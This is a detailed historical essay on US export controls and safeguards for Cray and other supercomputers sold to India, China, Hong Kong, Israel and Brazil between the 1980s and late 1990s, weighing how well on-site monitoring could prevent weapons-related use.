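The first and last rows can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The 1986 report was about two specific demands, for American operators and for surprise inspections. Washington apparently did give up the demand for operators, since Milhollin wrote that Indians ran the machine, and he had every reason to mention American control if it existed. Americans could still be in the building and watch. If they were there regularly, they had little need for surprise inspections.

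The Indian weather service therefore probably operated the computer while Americans on site checked what it ran. The two Indian accounts from 1996 support this, and so does the date when the supervision reportedly ended. In February 1994 the American threshold for a supercomputer rose from 195 Mtops to 1,500. A single-processor X-MP was above the old limit and far below the new one, so the legal reason for guarding it disappeared in the same year that, according to Martin and Raghuram, American security ended.

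It is less clear who employed the Americans. Siddhartha's slides refer to U.S. government officials, but the standard conditions of later years assigned much of this work to the exporting company's representatives, and Cray's engineers already had a reason to be in New Delhi under the maintenance agreement. Indian scientists may not have cared whether an American in the machine room worked for the government or for Cray.

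The accounts also disagree about what India was allowed to run on the computer. A limit to "non-nuclear" use would have allowed much other science, including military work. Martin and Raghuram write that the United States blocked the computer's use in both space and nuclear research. JTA's version, which allowed only weather work, is the narrowest and best fits the machine's actual use. The terms almost certainly also barred Soviet citizens, because the State Department papers of 1985 describe a ban on nationals of proscribed countries as a condition of every supercomputer export.

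### The engineers who were turned away

In May 1992, Indian newspapers reported that aeronautical engineers had asked to use the weather service's Cray and had been refused. The Times of India wrote that they needed it for "urgent calculations" for the Light Combat Aircraft and for surface-to-surface missiles, and blamed "American highhandedness". Cray officials were pleased with the story and cited it as proof that the safeguards worked, according to Auerbach's Washington Post report on the Bangalore sale, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993).

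The refusal helps show how narrow the permitted use was. A rule against nuclear work alone would not have excluded all of these calculations, which were for a fighter aircraft. The United States also supported the aircraft itself. By the end of 1985, it had agreed to export General Electric engines for the first version, and Reagan had offered further technology for the aircraft in the same letter that approved the supercomputer. The engineers still could not use the American computer, even for a few hours at a time.

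The incident is also evidence that someone enforced the terms three years after delivery, even though the work was urgent and the Indian government wanted it done. But these engineers had asked openly, so the incident does not show whether the monitors would have noticed a missile calculation that a member of the weather center's own staff ran under another name.

### The order from Bangalore

The Indian Institute of Science was a much harder case. In The Washington Post on April 1, 1990, Milhollin reported that American companies wanted to sell supercomputers to the institute and to the Indian Institute of Technology. Researchers at both studied supersonic combustion and the stresses on rocket bodies, and one project used computers to model solid rocket fuel. Milhollin argued that their findings would be used directly in missiles. In 1989, India had launched its first intermediate-range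 missile, whose first stage was a solid-fuel rocket from the civilian space program.

That launch was one of several reasons Washington had become more wary since 1987. In May 1989, two months after the weather Cray entered service, CIA director William Webster testified in Congress that India seemed to be developing a hydrogen bomb, as Milhollin noted in the same article. The Indian government denied trying to develop any nuclear weapons. Milhollin also questioned whether India would keep its promises. It had agreed to use the plutonium from two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur only for peaceful purposes, but he wrote that it was now threatening to declare itself free of that restriction.

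Supervision would also have been harder in Bangalore, as at any university that opened its computer to the whole faculty. A guard at the weather center could turn away aeronautical engineers because they had no business there, but in Bangalore they could have been authorized users, and a monitor would have had to read their programs to decide whether they were acceptable. Cray's best evidence from New Delhi was therefore of limited use in arguing for the second sale.

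Agencies in Washington were divided over the exports, and the Pentagon's position is unclear. In April 1990 Milhollin complained that the Pentagon now supported sales it had vetoed under Reagan, but the version of his article published the following winter counted it among the opponents.

Cray built the Bangalore computer, serial number 1205, around 1990 at a price of about $10 million, apparently expecting a license to follow. The agencies then spent two years disputing how to prevent anyone from using the machine to design nuclear weapons or missiles. According to a trade newsletter item reproduced in Halan's *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (1993), they proposed placing Cray representatives at the institute, and the Indian government refused. India had also objected to a foreign presence in 1986, but at that time both governments wanted an agreement enough to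 reach one.

The Bush administration never settled the question. It apparently never issued a final refusal, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting and withdrew. By then the X-MP design was about eleven years old, and other customers could get a newer Cray for the same money. In March 1993, number 1205 was still on the factory floor with its outer panels off, and Cray was using it to test replacement parts for other machines.

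### Did the refusals create the Param?

By the time the sale collapsed, India was making its own supercomputers. The best known was the Param, from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government body in Pune. Lisa Kjaer, who handled international trade affairs in Cray's Washington office, told Auerbach that the United States had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Auerbach wrote that India paid for the project because it was tired of licensing battles in Washington. The headline of the newsletter's version went further, suggesting that India built its own computers because it could not buy the Cray.

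The dates rule out the Bangalore dispute as the reason India set up C-DAC. On August 10, 1988, a minister told the Lok Sabha (1988), the lower house of Parliament, that the government had already set up C-DAC and given it three years to develop a parallel computer. The record gives the target speed as 100 megaflops, about half the speed of the Cray then on order, so the figure may be a misprint for 1,000. C-DAC introduced the Param in October 1991, more than a year before India abandoned the second Cray.

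| Date | Purchases from Cray | Indian computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Deadlock over safeguards, then a tentative accord | An aerospace laboratory in Bangalore completes a first parallel computing project |
| October 1987 | Agreement on the X-MP/14 | |
| August 1988 | X-MP/14 on order | C-DAC already at work, with a three-year target |
| March 1989 | X-MP/14 in service | |
| From 1989 | | Nuclear and defense laboratories begin their own projects |
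| About 1990 | Cray builds the Bangalore machine | |
| October 1991 | Dispute over safeguards continues | C-DAC introduces the Param |
| December 1992 | India withdraws | |

The earlier quarrel is a more likely reason for India's decision to set up C-DAC. The government founded it within about a year of accepting a smaller Cray than it wanted, after long and public arguments about sovereignty. This timing fits Auerbach's account if the "licensing battles" were those of 1985 to 1987. But India had other reasons too. Before the first sale went through, critics at home had attacked Gandhi's policy of modernizing through Western imports. By 1986, while India still expected to get an American machine, the aerospace laboratory had shown that linked processors could handle airflow calculations. In his August 1988 answer, the minister described the Cray order and the Indian projects as parts of one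 policy.

The conditions on the weather Cray probably influenced India as much as any refusal. According to Martin and Raghuram, India's main nuclear research center and a defense research group built supercomputers because the United States had blocked the Cray's use in space and nuclear research. Siddhartha's slides date the start of these efforts to 1989 or later, after the machine had arrived and the laboratories knew they could not use it. The strict limits kept weapons scientists away from the American computer, but also gave them a reason to build their own without American supervision.

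A change in technology let India build the Param fairly cheaply. A Cray used a few very fast processors, while the Param linked up to 256 small ones that were readily available on the open market. The export controls restricted finished supercomputers far more effectively than they restricted the parts.

### What "28 times more powerful" meant

Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. He did not explain the figure, but it can be reconstructed from peak speeds. The newsletter item lists a peak of 6 gigaflops (6,000 megaflops) for the Param 8600. An early X-MP processor peaked at about 210 megaflops. *CRI Cray X-MP*, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, lists a peak of 941 megaflops for the center's later four-processor model, or about 235 per processor. The Param's peak was therefore 26 to 29 times that of a single-processor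 X-MP, depending on the model.

The comparison was almost certainly between the two machines' theoretical maximum speeds. The Param could approach its maximum only by keeping all its processors busy at once. Each processor had its own memory and exchanged data with the others by sending messages, so a programmer had to divide the problem into parts that rarely needed to wait for one another. A program written for a Cray would need substantial changes to work this way.

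The price in the same article is also misleading when set beside the speed. Auerbach put the cost of a Param at $350,000, against $10 million for a basic Cray, but the Param came in different sizes, and the article does not indicate that the $350,000 machine was the one with the 6-gigaflop peak. In 1996 Martin and Raghuram put the latest Param at only 2 gigaflops, so the quoted speed evidently varied with the configuration.

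The weather center tested three Indian computers by having its forecasting programs adapted for them: the Param, the nuclear center's Anupam and the aerospace laboratory's Flosolver. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the Param version, told Martin and Raghuram that its results were not exact, that it did not gain enough speed from extra processors, and that its performance was unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program had been designed for a Cray and that the Param had met the benchmarks anyway. He produced test results in which the running time fell sharply. Neither man was neutral, because Bhasin had since left C-DAC for the company that sold Crays and Bhatkar was defending his own product.

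The aerospace laboratory made similar claims for its machine. In Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994), U. N. Sinha, the head of the Flosolver team, said it cost 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the weather Cray, and had the same computing power. The government had enough confidence in the machine to ask the laboratory to build one, but only as a standby for the Cray. The later machines named in the weather center's history are Crays and IBMs.

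### Vindication or horror story?

Milhollin regarded the failed sale as a success. "The fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer vindicates our policy", he told Auerbach. In his view, a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Cray thought the safeguards for number 1205 were adequate and that Washington had lost a sale for nothing. Kjaer conceded that Cray's computer was better, but said it was not better by enough to overcome India's anger at having to give up control over how it used the machine. Willard Workman, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the affair a "horror story" for both nonproliferation and business.

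Both arguments depend on how good the Param was. If it was 28 times as powerful as the X-MP in practice, Milhollin's comparison was backwards, because India had already built the more powerful machine, the assault rifle, and the Americans had withheld the weaker one, the pistol. If the Param was slow and difficult to use, the delay did deprive Indian scientists of something valuable, but the Param was less of a threat to Cray than Kjaer suggested.

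The evidence favors Milhollin on this point. In 1996 the nuclear research center was planning to buy a Cray, even though it had its own supercomputers. H. K. Kaura, the head of its computer division, said it needed one for high-speed jobs that the parallel machines would have to be modified to run. If a weapons laboratory still wanted a Cray after several years of effort, the controls had kept something useful from it.

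Workman's complaint is still valid, because US officials could not check what India ran on its own machines. Auerbach also pointed out that India was free to sell them to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya. The known foreign buyers were less alarming: universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and two research institutes in Russia. According to Siddhartha's slides, India itself began to require export licenses for parallel supercomputers in April 1995.

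Any advantage from the delay was brief. Milhollin complained in The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) that Digital Equipment had shipped a supercomputer to the same Bangalore institute in 1996. IBM also delivered a machine to the supercomputer center there, with Commerce Department approval. Tech Monitor reported the IBM machine's capacity as more than 11,000 Mtops, roughly 35 times the rating of the single-processor X-MP that the weather service had operated under American supervision.

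## On what terms were supercomputers sold to China and Hong Kong?

Five days before he left office in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of a Cray M92 to China's weather service. A dispute over missile exports delayed the sale until November, when the Clinton administration approved it again and promised continuous monitoring. Cray had apparently still not delivered the computer by August 1994. China was a proscribed country, so the sale needed the consent of COCOM's other members as well as an American license. Hong Kong had easier access to American technology, under British rule and after its return to China in 1997. But when its observatory bought a much faster Cray in 1999, the American government required cameras in the computer room and barred most of the staff from using the machine.

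### China's place in the rules

Until the early 1970s, the United States and its allies restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. COCOM began treating the two countries alike in 1972, and a presidential decision, available in the CIA Reading Room, did the same for American controls on computers. From 1981, China could buy more advanced goods than the Soviet Union could.

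The Reagan administration's guideline was called the "two-times" policy because it was meant to allow China products about twice as advanced as those approved for the Soviet Union. By January 1983, according to papers for a cabinet-level review board, Commerce and Defense had agreed on how to apply it to only 32 of more than 400 product categories. Computers accounted for almost 41 percent of the license applications for China, and officials assessed each one on 14 technical measurements, compared with two for many non-communist countries, one of which was the processing data rate. Even under the two-times policy, China usually got much less sophisticated equipment than India or Yugoslavia could buy.

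In a letter in the same file, Reagan's science adviser, Keyworth (1982), supported the disputed sale of a HYSHARE 700 computer to China. The machine used mid-1970s hardware but had twice the analog computing capability of a version that China could already buy. Keyworth accepted that it might help China calculate missile trajectories, but he thought this would do the United States little harm because China's missiles were there to deter the Soviet Union. That argument would not have applied to a sale to Moscow, which helps explain why China got easier terms.

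In December 1985 COCOM introduced a "green line" policy, which gave China preferential treatment for 27 categories of goods, and it kept relaxing the rules until early 1989. After the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing that June, COCOM canceled its plans for further relaxation but left the existing preferences in place. The Bush administration refused licenses for exports to the Chinese military and police, but a civilian weather service could still buy American computers. China lost most of its advantage over the Soviet bloc in June 1990, when COCOM relaxed the rules for all the proscribed countries.

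### What China could buy before 1993

China's State Meteorological Administration bought from Control Data before it turned to Cray. Around 1988, Tech Monitor reported that the agency had ordered a Cyber 992, one of Control Data's largest mainframes, for $12.6 million. The price included 13 workstations and a smaller Cyber to handle data from China's first weather satellite in real time.

China's oil industry also wanted large foreign computers, because oil companies locate deposits by processing enormous numbers of seismic recordings. The industry faced the same speed limit as the weather service. Before the M92, the United States and its allies had not sold China any computer faster than 70 million calculations per second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Choice Signals Pressure for Rights in China*. A computer under this limit was too slow to need the full set of supercomputer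 safeguards, but the exporter might still need a validated license and COCOM's approval.

In 1988 the weather service also ordered a Chinese computer, the Galaxy-II, from the military university in Changsha that was developing it. The machine went into use in October 1993. The CIA's *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994) estimated its rating at 400 to 500 Mtops, about the same as a Western workstation that cost less than $100,000. The Galaxy-II's clock was slower than that of a 1978 Cray-1. CIA analysts thought the machine was adequate for forecasts several days ahead, but that Chinese meteorologists would almost certainly prefer a Cray. Most of the world's forecasting centers had one, so a Cray would also make it easier to share programs with foreign colleagues.

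### Bush approves the Cray M92

Bush approved the sale of the M92 to China on January 15, 1993. Time reported that he overrode the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and several members of Congress. They feared that China would use the computer to simulate nuclear explosions and develop weapons faster. Critics also thought that China might share it with Iran. The sale continued Bush's policy of protecting relations with China despite strong opposition in Congress.

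Time put the M92's speed at 650 million calculations per second and the Los Angeles Times at 958 million. The machine had two Y-MP processors, with a combined peak speed of 667 megaflops and a composite theoretical performance, the rating used for export, of about 958 Mtops. Time therefore seems to have rounded the peak speed, while the Los Angeles Times reported the export rating without naming the unit. If the old ceiling of 70 million was also in Mtops, the M92 was almost 14 times as fast as anything China had been allowed to buy, and India's X-MP, at about 316 Mtops, had a rating more than four times that ceiling.

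The reported price also varied, from $2 million in the January report to $8 million or $10 million in November. The $8 million figure appears in two separate November reports and is probably the most reliable.

It is unclear whether Cray ever held a usable license from the Bush administration. White House sources confirmed on January 19 that the government had granted one, but a Cray spokesman said the same day that the company had received no official notice. Either way, Cray could not ship the computer because COCOM had not yet given its approval.

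### Clinton approves it again

Clinton had accused Bush of coddling China, and the Clinton administration did not complete the sale at first. In August 1993 it imposed sanctions on China for selling missile components to Pakistan. This was the second time in two years that the United States had found China in violation of international guidelines on missile exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Whitaker (1993) reported in *US lifts ban on sale of computer* that the missile dispute had blocked the Cray sale.

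Commerce Department officials disclosed the new approval on November 18, the day before Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in Seattle. The Los Angeles Times' *Executives Press Clinton to Smooth U.S.-China Ties* described it as a goodwill gesture and an "agreement in principle". The buyer was still the State Meteorological Administration, which wanted to forecast typhoons, floods and other natural disasters. A White House official said the sale did not require lifting the missile sanctions because the computer was for civilian use. Japan and several European governments still had to consent, but the administration expected them to.

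*Clinton Raises Disputes Directly with Japan, China Leaders* (Odessey, 1993) reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher defended the sale partly as a way to reduce the trade deficit with China. He put the deficit at $20 billion a year, about 2,500 times the computer's price. The sale mattered more as a signal to Beijing and to American companies that were complaining about lost business. The chairman of Hughes Aircraft had recently written to Clinton that the sanctions could cost his company a billion dollars.

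### The promised monitoring

The White House official told the Los Angeles Times that China had agreed to an "unprecedented security regime that includes continuous monitoring", but he would not explain how it would work. Christopher said only that the safeguards would restrict the computer to weather prediction. The terms probably came from the standard conditions for high-risk buyers, such as approved programs, inspected logs and on-site representatives of the exporter.

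The monitoring may have been "unprecedented" for China, but India had already accepted American supervision of its weather Cray. It would still have been a large concession from Beijing, which resisted visits by American officials to check on exported computers until June 1998, according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a congressional investigation of technology transfers. Even the agreement reached that year allowed inspectors to confirm only where a computer was, not what it was doing. If China did accept continuous monitoring in 1993, Cray's employees may have been expected to do it, since a maintenance engineer is easier to accept than a government inspector.

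Nobody seems to have tested the arrangement by the following summer. On August 3, 1994, the CIA discussed what would happen "if" someone diverted a Cray at the weather center, and compared the center's Galaxy-II with the Cray systems its meteorologists would rather have. This is good evidence that the M92 had not arrived. Cray may have delivered it, or a different model, later.

Meanwhile, the legal basis for strict safeguards was weakening. The supercomputer threshold rose to 1,500 Mtops in February 1994, so the M92, at 958 Mtops, no longer counted as a supercomputer. Johnston notes that the Clinton administration had excluded China from its first round of relaxation, so the M92 was still not freely exportable there, but Commerce no longer had to treat the sale as a supercomputer case. COCOM's members also lost their veto when the organization dissolved in March.

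The weather service soon had a much faster American computer. *SP2/32*, an entry in the TOP500 database of the world's fastest computers, records that IBM installed a 32-processor machine there in 1995. Its peak speed was 8.5 gigaflops, nearly 13 times that of the M92. The machine was very probably rated above 1,500 Mtops. If so, IBM would have needed a supercomputer license and the buyer would have had to accept a security plan.

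After the January 1996 reform, an American company could sell a computer as fast as the M92 to a civilian or military buyer in China without a validated license, unless it knew, or the government warned it, that the buyer wanted the machine for weapons work. Under a rule in the Federal Register (1994), decontrol also ended license conditions, so the monitoring might have lasted only about two years even if Cray had delivered the M92 right after the November approval.

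### How much would the M92 have helped weapons designers?

The House Select Committee later published estimates of the computer performance needed to model nuclear weapons. They depend heavily on how much data a country has from real explosions:

| Type of weapon | With test data (Mtops) | With some test data (Mtops) | Without test data (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | 200–400 | 400–1,000 | 400–4,000 |
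| Intermediate | 200–400 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 |
| Advanced or aging | 400–10,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 |

The committee believed China had test data for rudimentary weapons and some data for intermediate ones. The M92 was more than fast enough for rudimentary weapons, but so was the Galaxy-II. The M92 fell just short of the speed range for intermediate weapons. For advanced weapons, China's needs depended on which tests it had carried out and whether it had obtained American or Russian test programs.

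These ranges are not sharp limits because, as the committee acknowledged, a designer with a slower computer can simplify the model or wait longer for the result. The M92 would probably have helped Chinese designers mainly by letting them try more variations of a warhead in the same time. The CIA concluded that a diverted Cray would be significantly more useful for nuclear calculations than the Galaxy-II. That conclusion supports the agencies that objected in January 1993, but it doesn't show that China needed the Cray to build any particular weapon.

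Cray's officials replied that even after the sale, China would have only about one-twentieth of the computing power of advanced nations. This was a weak defense because a weapons laboratory needs time on one fast computer, and it matters little how many others the country has.

The sellers' better argument was that a weather service is easy to supervise, as experience in New Delhi had suggested. But the CIA reported that the Beijing weather center's Galaxy-II had already been used for nuclear-weapons-related work. Forecasting occupied the machine for as little as four to six hours a day, which left plenty of time for other users.

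The CIA thought the visitors were most likely testing their software, because their own institute was due to receive a Galaxy-II that November. American weapons designers often did the same before a new computer arrived. Design work was possible but less likely, because the weather center was fairly open and its computers were connected to one another, so other researchers, including foreigners, might have noticed. The CIA released the report in 2003 with heavy redactions, and the evidence behind these judgments is still secret.

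The Galaxy-II was Chinese and carried no American safeguards, so this did not violate a license, but it showed that weapons scientists could get time on the weather center's computers. Safeguards would have had to keep them off a Cray in the same center, and the CIA wrote that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" such a diversion. Detection might have been enough to deter China if it expected to lose maintenance or future sales. But by late 1993 Washington had just approved a Cray sale during a dispute over missiles, which made it less believable that it would respond severely to a suspicious program.

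Clinton also defended the sale by arguing that China could get the weather computer elsewhere if the United States did not sell it (*Exchange With Reporters Prior to Discussions With Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa*, Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1993). Japan was the obvious alternative supplier, but it had agreed to consult Washington before such a sale, and any COCOM member could still veto it. Clinton was therefore probably wrong in November 1993, though his argument became stronger when COCOM dissolved four months later.

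### The Hong Kong Observatory's Cray

Hong Kong was a British territory until July 1, 1997, and the United States trusted its government to control strategic goods. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports to Hong Kong* (1992) shortened licensing times and eased exports of computers below the supercomputer level. It also removed the need for separate American permission to re-export certain goods from Hong Kong to mainland China.

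After the handover, Hong Kong kept its own customs system and a different status in American export rules. But China was now sovereign there, and American officials worried that Hong Kong would become a route for restricted technology. In 1997 the South China Morning Post reported that an American computer had reached a military research institute in Changsha after its maker sold it to a Hong Kong company. A congressional report in 1999 alleged that China was stealing nuclear secrets and using Hong Kong as a conduit.

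In this atmosphere, the observatory applied for its Cray, an SV1 made by Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray Research in 1996. The South China Morning Post's *Weather computer awaiting approval* gave its rating as 21,000 Mtops, about 22 times that of the M92, and its price as $10 million. The newspaper normally gave prices in Hong Kong dollars, which would make this about US$1.3 million. The Commerce Department had already approved the sale, and the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Justice and the arms control agency were expected to take about 30 days to review it. A sale to mainland China would have gone through a 10-day review and then a second review of up to three months.

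The Hong Kong Observatory put its Cray into service in 1999, according to its *Global Data Processing System Progress Report for 1999*. Tech Monitor reported that the observatory had to keep the computer behind a glazed wall, with closed-circuit cameras running 24 hours a day, and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer in weather forecasting, was not among them, although no one of his rank had been barred from the observatory's equipment before. "I can see it, but not touch it", he said. He understood the reason, and said that a computer able to model the atmosphere could model anything, including a nuclear bomb.

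The cameras and clearances limited who could reach the machine, but not what a cleared officer ran on it. By the end of 1999 the observatory was using the Cray for a single forecasting system, which produced a 48-hour forecast for a large part of Asia four times a day and a more detailed 24-hour forecast for the area around Hong Kong eight times a day. Because the schedule was so regular, other work would have been easy to spot in the logs.

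## Why were sales to Israel and other countries disputed?

The disputed sales to Israel and Brazil involved computers that American monitors could not easily check. The weather centers in New Delhi and Hong Kong ran forecasts, so other work would have stood out. Israel's universities wanted a machine that scientists in many fields could share over a network. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer wanted one for calculations that closely resemble those used in missile design, and Israel's Defense Ministry wanted one for a building that no American could enter. Israel and Brazil were friendly to Washington but, like India, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States eventually approved all three sales, but it was still blocking delivery to Embraer more than a year later.

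### The Technion's order

In 1988 the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, sought a Cray X-MP, and its American supporters began raising $3.5 million for the machine and related equipment. Technion scientists were already traveling to the United States and West Germany to run large computations on supercomputers, according to JTA's *U.S. Administration Contemplating Not Selling Supercomputer to Israel*, from about November 1989.

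The case against the sale rested largely on a 1987 study sponsored by the Pentagon. According to the Wisconsin Academy Review article, the study found that the Technion was helping to design the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, for Israel's ballistic missile. It also found that physicists from the Hebrew University worked at the Soreq nuclear laboratory, where scientists were developing the kind of programs needed for hydrogen bombs. The study concluded that Israel could not yet carry out the actual calculations.

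Opponents of the sale quoted the Technion's own fundraisers, who claimed that the Cray would finish in one month a project that took more than eight years on the university's existing equipment. That implies a machine about 100 times as fast. But Silver (1991), in *Computers, and a Sealed Room in Israel*, wrote that the Cray was only three or four times as powerful as the computer on campus. Silver worked at the Technion and wanted the sale to look harmless, while the fundraisers wanted donations. The larger figure may describe a single program that suited a vector machine unusually well.

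To reassure the US government, the Technion agreed to let American officials inspect the computer at any time without notice, a condition India had resisted in 1986. Inspectors could have seen who was using the machine, but they would have expected to find physicists and engineers running physics and engineering programs.

It is unclear whether the United States ever formally refused the license. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, an article from early 1995, states that it refused in 1989, but in November of that year a State Department spokesman said there was no decision yet. Silver had visited the departments in Washington two months earlier, and nobody would tell him yes or no. The Weizmann Institute, another Israeli research center, was waiting for an IBM 3090 less than a fifth as powerful as the X-MP. It considered canceling because it expected the machine to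 be obsolete within two years.

### Embraer and the missile team in Iraq

IBM proposed a $400,000 sale to Embraer, consisting of only two vector processors, which would raise Embraer's IBM mainframe to supercomputer speed. The dispute over the sale became serious in the summer of 1990 because Brazilian engineers were helping Iraq improve its missiles, and Iraq invaded Kuwait that August.

According to *Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?* (1990), a New York Times opinion article published four days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Embraer was part of the Brazilian team in Iraq. The article also said that Embraer exchanged staff with the Brazilian air force's research center next door, which was secretly enriching uranium. IBM replied that it had no evidence of any relationship between Embraer and Iraq. But a congressional background paper found "strong evidence" that Embraer staff had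 exchanged information with the Brazilian experts in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Computer Sale Splits U.S. Officials* (1990). The Commerce and State departments supported the sale, while the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed it. Twenty-five members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to the administration to object to the sale.

Supporters of the sale to Embraer argued that American inspectors could prevent misuse. But Embraer would be free to compute airflow around aircraft, and even at a single company with a fairly narrow purpose, an inspector could hardly tell that work from missile design. Brazil already had an IBM supercomputer under a security plan, but it processed only seismic data for oil exploration, so an auditor could have spotted anything else.

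A second application, for the University of São Paulo, raised both problems because the whole faculty would have had access to the computer and institutes on the campus were working on uranium enrichment and plutonium. Commerce sent the application back to IBM for more information. The Wisconsin Academy Review article noted that the machine ran at 110 megaflops, just above the limit of 100 then in use. Commerce wanted to raise that limit to several hundred, which would have let the university have the computer without a security plan.

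On December 13, 1990, the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1990) announced that President Bush had approved several long-pending computer exports to Brazil, India and China, with "stringent safeguards" to keep them in peaceful civilian use. The statement did not name the buyers, but New Scientist's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* (1991), which Milhollin co-wrote, identified the IBM sale to Brazil as one of the exports. That sale stalled because Brazil would not promise to keep the computer out of military work or to keep it in the country, so whether inspectors could enforce such a promise was not tested. In February 1992, American officials were still blocking delivery to Embraer, according to *The Bombs From Brazil*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor. That June, supercomputers were still on the agenda for talks between the two governments.

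### One large computer or several small ones?

In November 1994 the United States approved nine computers for Israeli universities and research institutes. The Wisconsin Project, which opposed such sales, listed them with their ratings:

| Buyer | Maker and rating (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| Tel Aviv University | IBM 6,796; Cray 5,225 |
| Hebrew University | IBM 1,421 |
| Bar-Ilan University | IBM 1,421; Silicon Graphics 1,071 |
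| Weizmann Institute | Silicon Graphics 1,334; Cray 1,325; IBM 1,278 |
| Technion | IBM 1,278 |

Only the two computers for Tel Aviv met the threshold then in force for supercomputers, 1,500 Mtops. The others all fell somewhat below it, perhaps because the buyers or makers chose them with the limit in mind.

The larger Cray was for the Inter-University Computation Center, whose network connected Israel's main universities. Scientists at the Technion, the Hebrew University and the Weizmann Institute would all be able to use it, including colleagues of the people named in the 1987 study. The agencies argued about it for months and voted at two levels before the National Security Council made the final decision:

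| Agency | First vote on the large Cray | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | For | No change reported |
| State | For | No change reported |
| Defense | Against | No change reported |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Against | No change reported |
| Energy | Against | For the large Cray, against the smaller machines |

Opponents feared that the universities would use the computer for work on nuclear weapons and missiles. Supporters thought the security plan reduced this risk enough. The Wisconsin Project's account gives a separate reason only for the Energy Department, which changed its vote in the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, the higher of the two interagency bodies. The department reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb were less likely to be caught if they used a small computer inside their own institution.

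Cray similarly argued that weapons designers would not want to expose their data and programs on an open network. The company's staff would have access to the computer at all times, and technical committees would oversee Israel's compliance with its promise not to misuse it. A spokesman said that if someone ran a large and suspicious calculation, the U.S. government would know and could ask the Israeli government for a copy. But Cray admitted that it would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it if Israel diverted it.

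An American official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access" and called the conditions a fig leaf. He believed skilled scientists could get around them. The terms also let Israel use the machine to design aircraft. An expert would find it nearly impossible to distinguish airflow calculations for aircraft from missile work, or at least to do so with enough certainty to support a diplomatic protest.

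Energy was probably right that one shared computer is easier to supervise than several private ones. Its users compete for time, people from rival institutions help to run it, and the manufacturer's staff can examine the logs. On a laboratory's own machine, the people keeping the logs may be colleagues of the person misusing it. The rules also required less scrutiny of small computers, although a determined user could get much the same result from one by running it for longer. By the export ratings, a calculation that took one night on the large Cray would take about four nights on the Weizmann Institute's smaller one.

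But this is an argument for choosing the large computer over the small ones, and the government approved both. A scientist who wanted privacy could use a machine at his own institute, and one who needed more speed could use the network and disguise the work as aircraft design. So the official had the stronger argument against the sale that Washington approved, though he overstated it a little, because supervision could still have caught a careless user or someone whose project had no plausible civilian explanation.

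Remote access made the problem worse. According to the Wisconsin Academy Review article, a congressional investigation revealed in 1988 that two Israelis had worked on a nuclear detonation design on a Cray at Los Alamos after the laboratory denied them access. A friendly American technician let them connect over a telephone line from his garage. If this account is right, even an American weapons laboratory could not be sure who was using its computer remotely.

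### The university computers after approval

A year after the approval, the Times Higher Education's *Israel allowed first supercomputers* (1995) reported that Israel had signed an agreement to use the two large machines only for civil and educational purposes. In January 1996 the US government raised the limit for civilian buyers in the region to 7,000 Mtops, slightly above the rating of the faster machine. The conditions the agencies had spent months debating may therefore have applied only briefly.

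Israel soon asked to double the Cray's rating, to 10,425 Mtops, and to move the center to Ben-Gurion University, which is near the secret nuclear complex at Dimona. In February 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (1997) made Ben-Gurion the first name on a new list of foreign organizations to which sales required special licenses. Exporters now needed a license to sell the university computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops, as they would for a military buyer.

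That July, *Accusation of nuclear arms link hits Israel* (Times Higher Education, 1997) reported that the U.S. government had accused the university of breaking its agreement by using the Cray for nuclear research. The university denied doing any weapons research and said its work on the computer was publicly accessible. The published rule contains no accusation of a breach, and the newspaper was wrong to describe the list as a register of institutions that had misused or illegally resold American technology. A government news report by USIA described the list as naming organizations that Washington believed were engaged in proliferation. The listing is good evidence that officials suspected the university, but weak evidence that anyone misused the Cray. The newspaper attributed the suspicion to intelligence information and did not mention the computer's logs or monitors.

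### The Cray for a closed site

Cray also applied to sell Israel's Ministry of Defense a computer rated at 2,625 Mtops. The intelligence services were to use it at a secret site, and a Cray official said its work would be "crypto-analytics", meaning making and breaking codes. The U.S. Department of Defense provided the money to buy it, according to the Wisconsin Project's 1996 article *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

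In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies voted against the sale because Americans could not enter the site to verify what the computer was doing. They worried that Israel might use it to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. An official said the policy was to refuse countries of proliferation concern any computer that the United States could not safeguard, unless the computer was part of a program between the two governments. The American funding evidently did not qualify this sale for the exception.

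The stated purpose was plausible, since American codebreakers relied heavily on Crays. But almost every condition in a security plan would have required the intelligence service to show outsiders its programs, data or list of users. Even a remote connection that sent only usage records to Cray would have revealed something about secret work. An inspector could enter a university and ask questions, but with an intelligence service the United States could only trust the buyer or refuse the sale.

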